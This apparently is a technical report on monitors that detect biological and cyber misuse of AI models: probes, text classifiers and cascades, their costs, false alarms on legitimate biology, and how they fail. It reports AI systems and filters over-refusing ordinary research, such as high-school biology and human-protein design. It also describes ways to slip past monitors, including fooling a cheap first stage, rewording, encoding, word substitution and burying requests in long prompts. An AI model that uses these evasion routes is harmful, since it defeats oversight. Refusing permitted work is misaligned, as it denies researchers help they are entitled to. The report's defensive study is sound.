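Averaging two monitors' scores helps most when their errors are unrelated. If the scores have random errors of the same typical size, averaging reduces that size by 29% when the errors are unrelated, 13% when their correlation is 0.5, and only 2.5% when it is 0.9. A second monitor that fails on the same attacks as the first therefore uses more compute but adds little protection.

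Together, the probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and the Haiku 4.5 classifier missed far fewer of the recorded CBRN attacks than either did alone, and fewer than any other combination tested. Combining the Haiku 4.5 classifier with the smaller text classifier helped only modestly, although running two text classifiers takes more compute than running one and a probe.

To find the reason, the researchers ranked the attacks by each monitor's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did with each other. So the probe tends to give high scores to different attacks, even though all three monitors were trained on the same kind of data.

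This supports combining the two kinds of monitor, but it doesn't prove that activations contain something the text lacks. The probe also uses a larger model than either text classifier, and the researchers trained it with a different loss. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might have disagreed with the Haiku classifier just as often. The researchers also chose α using the same attacks they used to measure the result. That would normally make the result look too good, but the effect here is probably small because equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

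### Anthropic's production design

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is both a cascade and an ensemble. It handles an exchange in four steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes its response.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the response continues and no other monitor reads it.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
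4. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is too high.

The formula for the last step is:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a microbiology question a logit of 2, which is enough to send it to the classifier. If the classifier gives it −3, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier gives it 1, the final logit is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55. The probe's logit still affects the result after the text classifier has run, unlike in the earlier biology experiment, where the large classifier's output alone determined the result. The probe's larger weight doesn't necessarily give it more influence, because one monitor's logits may typically be larger than the other's.

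Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which the monitors score conversations but don't act on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system would therefore have allowed more than 99% of the traffic the probe flagged, so the probe would have been unusable if it had refused queries by itself at this threshold.

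### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the production system needs about 40 times less computation than their exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this reduction. The table shows how much computation each of their systems needs, on a scale where the older design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, is 100.

| System | Relative cost | Change from the row above |
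|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | – |
| One exchange classifier reading everything | 150 | 1.5 times as much |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5.4 times less |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 7.9 times less |

Together, the two reductions cut compute about 43-fold, which the researchers round to 40. The baseline for that figure is the system in the table that uses the most compute. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

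The 5.4-fold reduction came before Anthropic added a probe. The researchers attribute a factor of about 3 to the newer classifier model and more efficient software, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. The cost formula gives a 2.3-fold saving. The smaller text classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade should have used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger one on everything. The paper does not explain the gap, but by either calculation the cascade contributed only about a factor of 2.

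The cascade's first-stage classifier read everything and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe removes almost all of that compute. If the probe had also passed on 10% of traffic, the total would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.10, or about 4.3-fold. Because it passed on only 5.5%, the total fell to 0.055. The full saving is 0.43 ÷ 0.055, or about 7.9-fold, close to the reported figure.

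The same paper also reports a separate 100-fold cost saving on the recorded CBRN attacks, where a cascade with a probe stopped more attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone. That implies the classifier read only about 1% of exchanges. In production it read 5.5%, which makes the saving about 18-fold by the same measure. The difference comes from the choice of threshold, and for biological weapons the more cautious setting is worth the extra cost.

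These figures also suggest that the probe should not work alone. If the older design in the table added about 23.7% to the model's computation, as the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues did, the production system adds about 0.8%, nearly all of it for the text classifier. Removing the text classifier would therefore save less than 1% of the model's computation, but Anthropic would lose the extra detection that the ensemble provides and would rely on a monitor that flags more harmless science. The estimate is rough because the older system in the table protected a different model, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

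The choice is harder for a developer whose only text classifier is very expensive, or who has to monitor every step of a long agent session. Alfano and colleagues designed their cyber probe for such sessions and reported its accuracy without a second monitor. But Khatri advises never using a probe as the only safety control, because probes can learn shortcuts and get worse when the model or the kind of text changes.

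### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of text monitor. They prompted Gemini models to detect cyberattack requests, without any fine-tuning. The models answered yes or no and gave no score to average with the probe's, so the researchers built a cascade with two thresholds instead of an ensemble.

They compared monitors by a weighted error on their test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Lower is better:

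| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |

The probe did slightly worse than the two larger models and better than the smallest, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When it handed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower error than either alone. Beyond a certain share, handing over more prompts made the results worse, presumably because Flash overturned some of the probe's correct judgments.

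Kramár and colleagues also say that a cascade can beat Flash with about one-fiftieth (2%) of its computation. But handing 8% of prompts to Flash should take at least 8% of that computation, unless those prompts were much shorter than average. The two figures probably describe different settings, with the cascade already beating Flash when it hands over around 2% of prompts and reaching its lowest error at around 8%.

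The small gain in accuracy is uncertain, because the error bars of most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best settings by looking at the test results. The large saving in cost is much better established. Flash, the smaller text monitor, worked better with the probe than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning.

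### What the cheap monitor never passes on

In a cascade, the text classifier, which takes more compute, runs only on requests that the probe flags. If the probe gives a dangerous request a low score, the system treats it as harmless, even if the text classifier would easily have detected the danger. Anthropic's ensemble doesn't fix this, because it combines the scores only after the probe has flagged a request.

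The probe's escalation threshold therefore limits what the entire system can catch:

detection rate = share of attacks the probe passes on × share of those that the final decision flags

If the probe forwards 95% of attacks to the text classifier and the classifier flags 98% of those, the system catches 93% of all attacks. A perfect text classifier would raise this only to 95%. When the probe causes most of the misses, further improving the classifier gains little.

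The remedy is to have the probe pass more cases to the classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so a developer can spend nearly the entire budget on those cases. If Anthropic doubled the share of traffic the probe passes on, from 5.5% to 11%, the relative cost in the table would rise from 3.5 to about 7, still a quarter of the cost of the text-classifier cascade. More harmless biology requests would go to the classifier, but if it cleared them, users would face at most a short delay.

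Another option is for the first monitor to check only whether a conversation is about biology. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast their probe, which is meant to detect attacks, with the first monitor in OpenAI's system, which checks only the subject. Recognising the subject should be easier than recognising a disguised attack, so such a filter may miss fewer dangerous requests. However, it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second monitor, which uses more compute. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, but the filter would save very little compute on a service for biologists.

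Neither remedy removes the problem when someone is looking for a way through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small weakness in the first-stage monitor could give an attacker a significant advantage, because fooling it is enough to keep a prompt away from the stronger model. A cascade's gains on a fixed set of recorded attacks may therefore not carry over to live ones. The slower classifiers that Anthropic runs after a response is sent could catch some of what the probe missed, as long as the same probe doesn't select what they check.

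## How often do monitors flag legitimate biology?

Most exchanges that a biology monitor flags are harmless, even if the monitor is very accurate, because attempts to build a weapon are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges and at most 10 harmful ones, so about 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes. Anthropic's probe-based system refused only 0.05% of all traffic, according to a 2026 report, but those refusals mainly affect people who ask about biology. In tests from the same year, some AI services refused more than half of ordinary research requests.

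### Rare harm, many false alarms

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harm is (h), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f):

share of flags that are harmful = d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

If the monitor in the example catches 80% of harmful exchanges, 8 of its 1,008 flags (0.8%) are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only two correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 wrong ones. Even a monitor that caught every harmful exchange would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or one mistake per 100,000 harmless exchanges, for half of its flags to be correct.

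A developer who fears a pandemic might accept automatically blocking 125 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, since most of the people affected lose only one answer. Human review is harder to sustain. A service that handles a million exchanges a day would get 1,008 flags. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them would take 168 hours, so the service would need 21 full-time reviewers to find eight harmful exchanges a day.

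Counting flags per account helps, because someone trying to build a weapon would probably need dozens of answers. If each account sends 50 requests and every harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, only about 1 in 850 harmless accounts will get two or more flags. But a virologist's requests are much more likely to look dangerous. If each has a 10% chance of a false flag, the virologist has a 97% chance of getting two or more. Counting flags therefore clears most of the public but leaves many biologists under suspicion.

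Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a flag is correct. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. The people in its five published case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. The count of about 35 suggests that such activity is rare, but it isn't a base rate, because one effort can involve many exchanges and Anthropic may have missed others.

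### What the production figures leave out

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the share of production traffic that each of their four systems refused, or would have refused, and cite 0.38% for the 2025 system:

| System | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
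| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 0.050% | 500 |

The probe-based system refuses far less often than the 2025 system, but the probe doesn't explain the drop. The refusal rate had already fallen to 0.073% with the older design and below 0.04% in two systems without a probe. One of those two had a rate of 0.036%, slightly lower than the probe-based system's 0.050%. That isn't good evidence against probes, because the systems protected different models and the researchers set their thresholds separately.

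An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among biologists. Suppose the published average is 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million exchanges, and biologists send 10,000 of those exchanges but receive 400 of the refusals. Their refusal rate is then 4%, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. A biologist who sends 50 requests a week would have about two refused.

The probe seems to make this imbalance worse, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The text classifier in the production system probably corrects many of these mistakes before they reach the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not publish the rates. Measuring the false-positive rate on scientists' conversations, not just on general chat, would show developers how scientists are affected.

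### When a few technical words decide the score

He and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to training that lets a few high-scoring stretches of text determine the result, so that a probe learns to react to technical terms such as pathogen names. They argue that adding harmless training data isn't enough by itself, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already included plenty of harmless scientific text and the false alarms persisted.

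Their remedy changes the training loss in two ways. Both start from the averaged logit, mₜ, which is the mean of the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens. The first change, Top-K pooling, takes the eight highest of these averages in an exchange and computes their mean:

z = (m₍₁₎ + m₍₂₎ + … + m₍₈₎) / 8

Training then compares σ(z) with the exchange's label. A harmful exchange needs eight high-scoring windows to get a high score, and a harmless one gets a low score only if its eight highest-scoring windows have a low average score.

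The second change is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges. Each window gets a weight, pₜ, that rises with its logit. The penalty, V, is the weighted variance of the logits around their weighted mean, μ:

pₜ = σ(mₜ / 2)

μ = Σ pₜmₜ / Σ pₜ

V = Σ pₜ(mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The full loss is:

L = BCE(y, σ(z)) + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V

The label y is 0 for a harmless exchange and 1 for a harmful one, which removes the penalty. Harmful exchanges are exempt because evidence of harm may be spread unevenly through them, with a dangerous request in one place and further details much later. Applying the penalty to every exchange in the chemistry experiments reduced performance.

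In an invented conversation about vaccines with 100 windows, the probe gives 92 windows a logit of −6 and the eight that mention a pathogen a logit of −2. Top-K pooling gives z = −2, a score of 0.12 and a loss of 0.13. The weighted variance is about 3.5, so the penalty adds 0.035. If all 100 windows had a logit of −6, the loss would be 0.002 and the penalty zero. Training therefore lowers the logits of the windows that mention the pathogen, even though the probe already classifies the conversation correctly.

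The two changes together raised performance on biology for all three models. These are log-space AUROCs averaged over the two biology tests, one with harmless conversations from ordinary chat and one with harmless conversations about biology:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Top-K pooling | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
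| Top-K pooling and variance penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

Top-K pooling accounts for most of the improvement. He and colleagues report that the full method raised the detection rate by 35.55% at a 1% false-positive rate. They probably mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they also report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, so a developer who looked at that measure alone would have missed most of the benefit.

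The new method's gain came mainly from the test that matters most to biologists, in which the harmless conversations were about biology. On Qwen3, the method scored 7 points higher than the softmax-weighted loss when the harmless conversations were ordinary chat, and the published averages imply a gain of about 32 points when they were about biology. On Gemma 2, the gains were about 1 point with ordinary chat and 27 points with biology. Some older designs also did well on the biology conversations. A softmax probe, which classifies an exchange after reading all of it, came within a point of the new method on Gemma 2 but was almost 15 points behind on Llama 3.1.

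The reason for the improvement is less certain than its size. He and colleagues describe Top-K pooling as requiring several windows to support a verdict, but neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight windows it uses can all come from a single stretch of 23 tokens. One token with an extreme logit appears in 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself. The pooling rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from different parts of a conversation. The researchers also report that eight windows worked better than four or 16 on the test sets themselves, so some of the gain could come from choosing a setting that suits those sets.

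### Crossword clues, games and expert conversations

To test directly whether monitors rely on keywords, He and colleagues combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 kinds of harmless request, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and geography questions. One Claude model wrote a prompt for each combination, and another rated how suspicious each prompt looked. The researchers kept the 448 prompts with the lowest rating.

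Every monitor, including the fine-tuned text classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the usual biology tests. The new method's AUROC was higher than the softmax-weighted loss's by 1.53 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 points on Qwen3, but another monitor beat the new method on both models. Since AUROC gives little weight to low false-positive rates, the practical gain could be larger than these differences. Text classifiers also make mistakes because of keywords, so sending a probe's false alarms to one won't correct them all.

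The new probe avoided some false positives but not others. When a novelist asked for believable names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola", the older probe flagged the request but the new one did not. The new probe also correctly cleared a discussion of laboratory robots that handle bacteria. But most of the probes, including the new one, flagged people asking how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Those conversations discuss transmission at length, and the only sign that they are harmless is that the disease isn't real.

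Long conversations between experts remain difficult for a similar reason. The new method suppresses brief spikes, but a virologist may use technical language in every sentence, so the eight highest windows will all have similarly high scores and the variance will be low. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method still performs worse in these conversations, where sustained technical discussion can resemble malicious planning. They suggest combining evidence from individual passages with a model of the conversation's overall structure, but they haven't tested this.

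### What happens to research requests

The clearest public example of broad blocking is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026 after deliberately blocking almost all biology queries. In the undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a tester sent the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions and it refused 43. It refused all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 virology questions. It answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older Claude model answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the model would be unlikely to refuse all 15 if its true refusal rate were below about 80%.

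The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic later told the press it had made its safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives for biological research. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. The update mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. The model still declined dual-use professional work, such as virology and molecular design, and passed those requests to a less capable model.

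Research tasks give a better picture of what working biologists face than exam questions do. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set kept the task the same but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They sent each request five times to 19 models. These are the refusal rates for six of them:

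| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or most tightly controlled organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the requests about human proteins. Some of them rarely refused any request. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts. But Grok 4.20 refused all 75, so a service can decline obvious requests for harm without blocking much ordinary protein design. The test did not include jailbreaks, which might have changed the ranking.

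Claude Opus 4.7 refused requests about human proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but it caught no more requests in the highest-risk group, where Opus 4.6 already refused 100%. Not all refusals in that group are correct, because it includes requests to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might do to develop an antidote. Weidener and colleagues count refusing such requests as successful detection when they score how well a model separates the groups, so a model can score higher by blocking some legitimate work.

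Refusal rates also varied with the type of task. On human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Almost all their refusals cited a general safety policy, not a particular risk, which suggests that a filter made most of the decisions.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks in which an AI agent analyses data and uses software. It included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 written to conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

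One pair of tasks shows how this can happen. The routine task was a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, work that can lead to an antivenom. The hazardous task was a request for help producing a protein described only in an attached file, and that protein was a toxin. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" would block the first request and allow the second. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), so the filters were probably reacting to similar wording in both.

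Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. None of these tests shows whether the filters used probes, text classifiers or both, so the results reflect what biologists experience but can't show which kind of monitor is better.

Blocks are especially disruptive for agents because one refusal can end a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's checks cover files and search results as well as the user's message, so a scientific paper the agent reads could also trigger a block, even if the question about it is harmless.

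People disagree over these figures partly because they count different things as mistakes. The same Anthropic page lists biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, yet advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Both can be true because, under a policy of blocking virology, blocking a vaccine researcher is a correct decision, however legitimate the research. Wintermute and colleagues therefore treat refusals of their routine tasks as a measure of strictness rather than as errors.

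### Reducing the harm to legitimate users

When a monitor blocks content that its policy permits, the first thing to try is training it on better examples of harmless content. Anthropic achieved the 85% reduction for Fable 5 by describing permitted uses in more detail, consulting experts, generating new training data and retraining its classifier. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through. Changing the training loss, as He and colleagues did, can reduce the remaining mistakes caused by keywords, but neither method helps researchers whose work the policy deliberately blocks.

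Escalating flagged requests to a second check reduces the harm from false alarms, even if the first monitor is no more accurate. In Anthropic's production design, the second stage clears nearly everything that the probe flags. Passing a request to a less capable model is also better for most users than refusing it, although a scientist may need the stronger one. The second check has to rely on something other than alarming vocabulary, or it will make the same mistakes as the first.

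Asking a more capable model to consider the request carefully may not solve this, because a model told to look for danger may wrongly reject ordinary research. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. These hazard results are preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks before the agents could judge them. But in one GPT-5.5 setup, the model also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, up from about 4% when it was asked to carry them out. The filter blocked another 40%.

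Of these remedies, only vetted access adds information missing from the conversation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and provides 542 prompts for testing them. Models would always answer general biology questions, including high-level ones about risky subjects. They would discuss dual-use methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses, only with verified researchers. A narrow third category, which includes ways to obtain dangerous pathogens, would remain closed even to most verified researchers. A monitor would then not have to apply the same threshold to a student and a virology laboratory.

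Anthropic says it manually examines an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security before lifting classifier restrictions. A large university can probably pass such a check more easily than an independent researcher or a small laboratory. Credentials also don't guarantee good intentions, as the working scientists in Anthropic's case studies show. A developer could therefore keep monitoring verified users but set a higher threshold for blocking them, and reserve human review for patterns that a user's stated research doesn't explain.

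## Do probes still work when requests are reworded, encoded or buried in long text?

A language model can understand a question about vaccines in English or Korean, on its own or in the middle of a long document. A probe, which reads the model's activations, will recognise a dangerous request across such changes only if two conditions hold. The activations must carry the request's meaning regardless of its form, and the probe must have learned to detect that meaning rather than some cue that came with it in the training data. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, provided the model understands the text, but the second often fails. Most of the tests concern general harm or cyber misuse, and very few concern biology.

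### Learning the phrasing instead of the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models to separate harmful requests of many kinds from harmless ones. Each probe was trained on one harmful collection and one harmless collection. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections, but they detected only 0% to 43.4% of the requests in two harmful collections they had not been trained on, AdvBench and HarmBench. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in an unfamiliar harmless collection, so their main error was classifying harmful requests as harmless.

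Three further experiments were run to find the reason. In the first, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on familiar datasets, usually above 95%, so a near-perfect score on such data doesn't require understanding meaning.

In the second, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful request while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes cleared only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests and flagged the rest. After GPT-4o rephrased the same requests, the Llama 3.1 probe cleared 96% of those derived from AdvBench and 98% of those derived from HarmBench, up from about 21% in both cases. Neither version was harmful, so the phrasing must have determined most of the classifications.

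The third used XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this superficial learning is inherent to probing, because changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because all the harmful training examples came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, with at most 500 from each. The probe could therefore use any consistent difference in style between the collections as effectively as the harm itself, and the training data included no harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

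Probes trained in other ways fail less badly. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, although they had serious trouble with closely matched requests. According to *Prompted to Discriminate*, Fomin found that classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC when tested on a collection left out of their training data. This loss is not directly comparable to the accuracy figures from Wang and colleagues. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks requests, while accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, which may be wrong for a new collection even if the ranking is good.

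### The model often knows more than the probe

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could make the distinction that the probes had missed.

*The Entanglement Wall* gives more direct evidence that the distinction is present in the activations. Probes and word-based classifiers trained on the same broad collections both did very well on familiar data. On the paper's 70 same-topic pairs, however, the probes had AUROCs of 0.701 to 0.860, while the word-based classifiers scored 0.535 to 0.567, barely better than guessing. The probes had therefore learned something beyond vocabulary.

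Training the activation-based classifiers on matched pairs instead raised their scores to between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. They scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two separate collections of pairs. But a word-based classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, so the harmful and legitimate requests probably differed consistently in wording as well as intent. The result is good evidence that better training examples help, but weaker evidence that the probe detects intent.

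Asking the monitored model to classify the request can also improve a probe's performance. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a probe on Llama 3.1 was trained without HarmBench and then tested on it. Adding a classification question raised its AUROC from about 81% to 91%. The average gain across nine datasets was smaller, at 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose score was already high.

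The Gemma results suggest that the question helps because the model represents different attacks more similarly when told to classify them. Without the question, the directions separating malicious prompts from harmless ones varied somewhat between sources, and a probe trained on the other sources reached an AUROC of only 0.74 on a new one. With the question, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

### Rewording and translation

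Google's cyber study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested rewording by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attack requests, with an automated check to confirm that the model's answers were still harmful. The probe selected for further work missed 8.58% of attack requests in their plain form and 42.46% after rewriting. Rewriting also hurt text monitors, though less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 20.65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 16.01% to 33.87%.

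A large language model used as a monitor therefore missed fewer rewritten requests than this probe, but the gap may be partly due to pooling. A probe with the same architecture but a different pooling rule missed 22.97% of the rewritten requests, almost as few as Flash.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive monitors are to wording. Their monitors read a model's activations after a conversation and predicted whether outside influence, such as a hint from the user, had changed its answer. Monitors that read the original conversation had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Monitors that were trained on paraphrases and also read a paraphrase scored 0.87 to 0.91. Changing the chat format but keeping the exact words lowered AUROCs only slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.97.

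The drop probably overstates the problem for misuse monitoring, because a faithful paraphrase of a dangerous biology question is still dangerous. Whether a hint sways a model, however, can depend on the exact wording, so a paraphrase may lose information needed to predict it.

Very few studies have tested this directly on biology requests. In the closest experiment, Bricken and colleagues used encoded or translated biological-weapons prompts. Detection from raw activations scored 0.90, but that score combines encoding and translation, which are quite different changes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used disguised biology prompts, but their ranking of monitors combines these with attacks written by people, so it doesn't show how the monitors perform on the disguised prompts alone. For text classifiers, the nearest evidence comes from Quan and colleagues, who saw a drop of about seven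 points when they made protein-design requests look like legitimate research.

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares a probe's detection rate on the same biology requests before and after paraphrasing or translation. Such a test would also need to include translated harmless biology questions. If translation raised every score, the probe would seem to work as well as before on harmful requests, but it would flag many more harmless questions, such as those from students who write in Korean.

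### A probe can see only what the model understands

Encoded requests distinguish the two claims better than reworded ones, because the model may not understand them at all. Using Llama 3.1, He and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on requests in five encodings. The AUROC was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama could not decode these requests, so its activations held almost no information about what they meant.

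The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to understand the encodings, without changing the probe. The probe's AUROC on encoded requests rose to 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. This is strong evidence that once the model could decode a request, it represented the content in much the same way as a plain-text request, so a probe that had not been trained on the encodings could still recognise it.

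The remaining gap between 99.90% and 98.85% means that the probe ranks a harmful request below a harmless one about once in 87 comparisons instead of about once in 1,000. A developer who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests might detect considerably fewer harmful ones as a result.

A probe's dependence on the model's understanding is often an advantage. If the model can't read a request, it usually can't give a useful answer either, so missing that request does little harm. If a customer has fine-tuned the model to read an encoding, the probe benefits from that training, whereas a separate text classifier has to understand the encoding by itself and is often a smaller model than the one it protects.

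A model may work out what a message means only as it writes its response, perhaps by decoding the message step by step. A probe applied only to the prompt could then miss content that a probe on the response would catch.

Text classifiers that receive only the response have a different problem, because the prompt can give words new meanings. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a bread recipe but tell it to write "sand" for flour and "cement" for yeast. The response alone would look like odd instructions for mixing building materials. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which replaced a response-only classifier, also receives the prompt, where the substitutions are defined.

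This is less of a problem for a probe on the response. As the model writes "sand", it uses the earlier instruction to choose its words, so the activations can reflect that "sand" means flour. Whether a particular probe uses that information depends on its training.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

In long prompts, a probe's pooling rule may lose the signal from a harmful request even if the model has interpreted the request correctly. Kramár and colleagues placed short cyberattack requests inside large amounts of code, making prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Except where noted in the table, the probes were trained only on much shorter text. The table also includes multi-turn conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and gradually become malicious, as well as harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

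| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
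| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 14.75% |

The mean probe failed because of dilution: a 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh them. If each token in the request got 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request would have 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt. In the paper's results, the standard attention probe missed nearly nine attacks in ten and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, which conflicts with the paper's description of attention probes as triggering too often on long text.

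Rules that keep the highest score avoid dilution but are more likely to raise false alarms as text gets longer. If a misleading spike occurs at one token in a million, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The moving-average probe, for example, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. The thresholds probably contributed to these false alarms, because the researchers set them using short prompts.

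The selected probe, which uses rolling means, did well on both counts. The published percentages imply that it missed seven of 231 long attacks, while the mean probe missed 229. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but it could explain the difference between the selected probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts.

Text monitors missed more of the long attacks than the selected probe did. Flash Lite missed more than half of them, and Pro missed four times as many as the probe. But Pro also raised fewer false alarms than the probe, so part of the gap between them reflects Pro's stricter standard for flagging a prompt.

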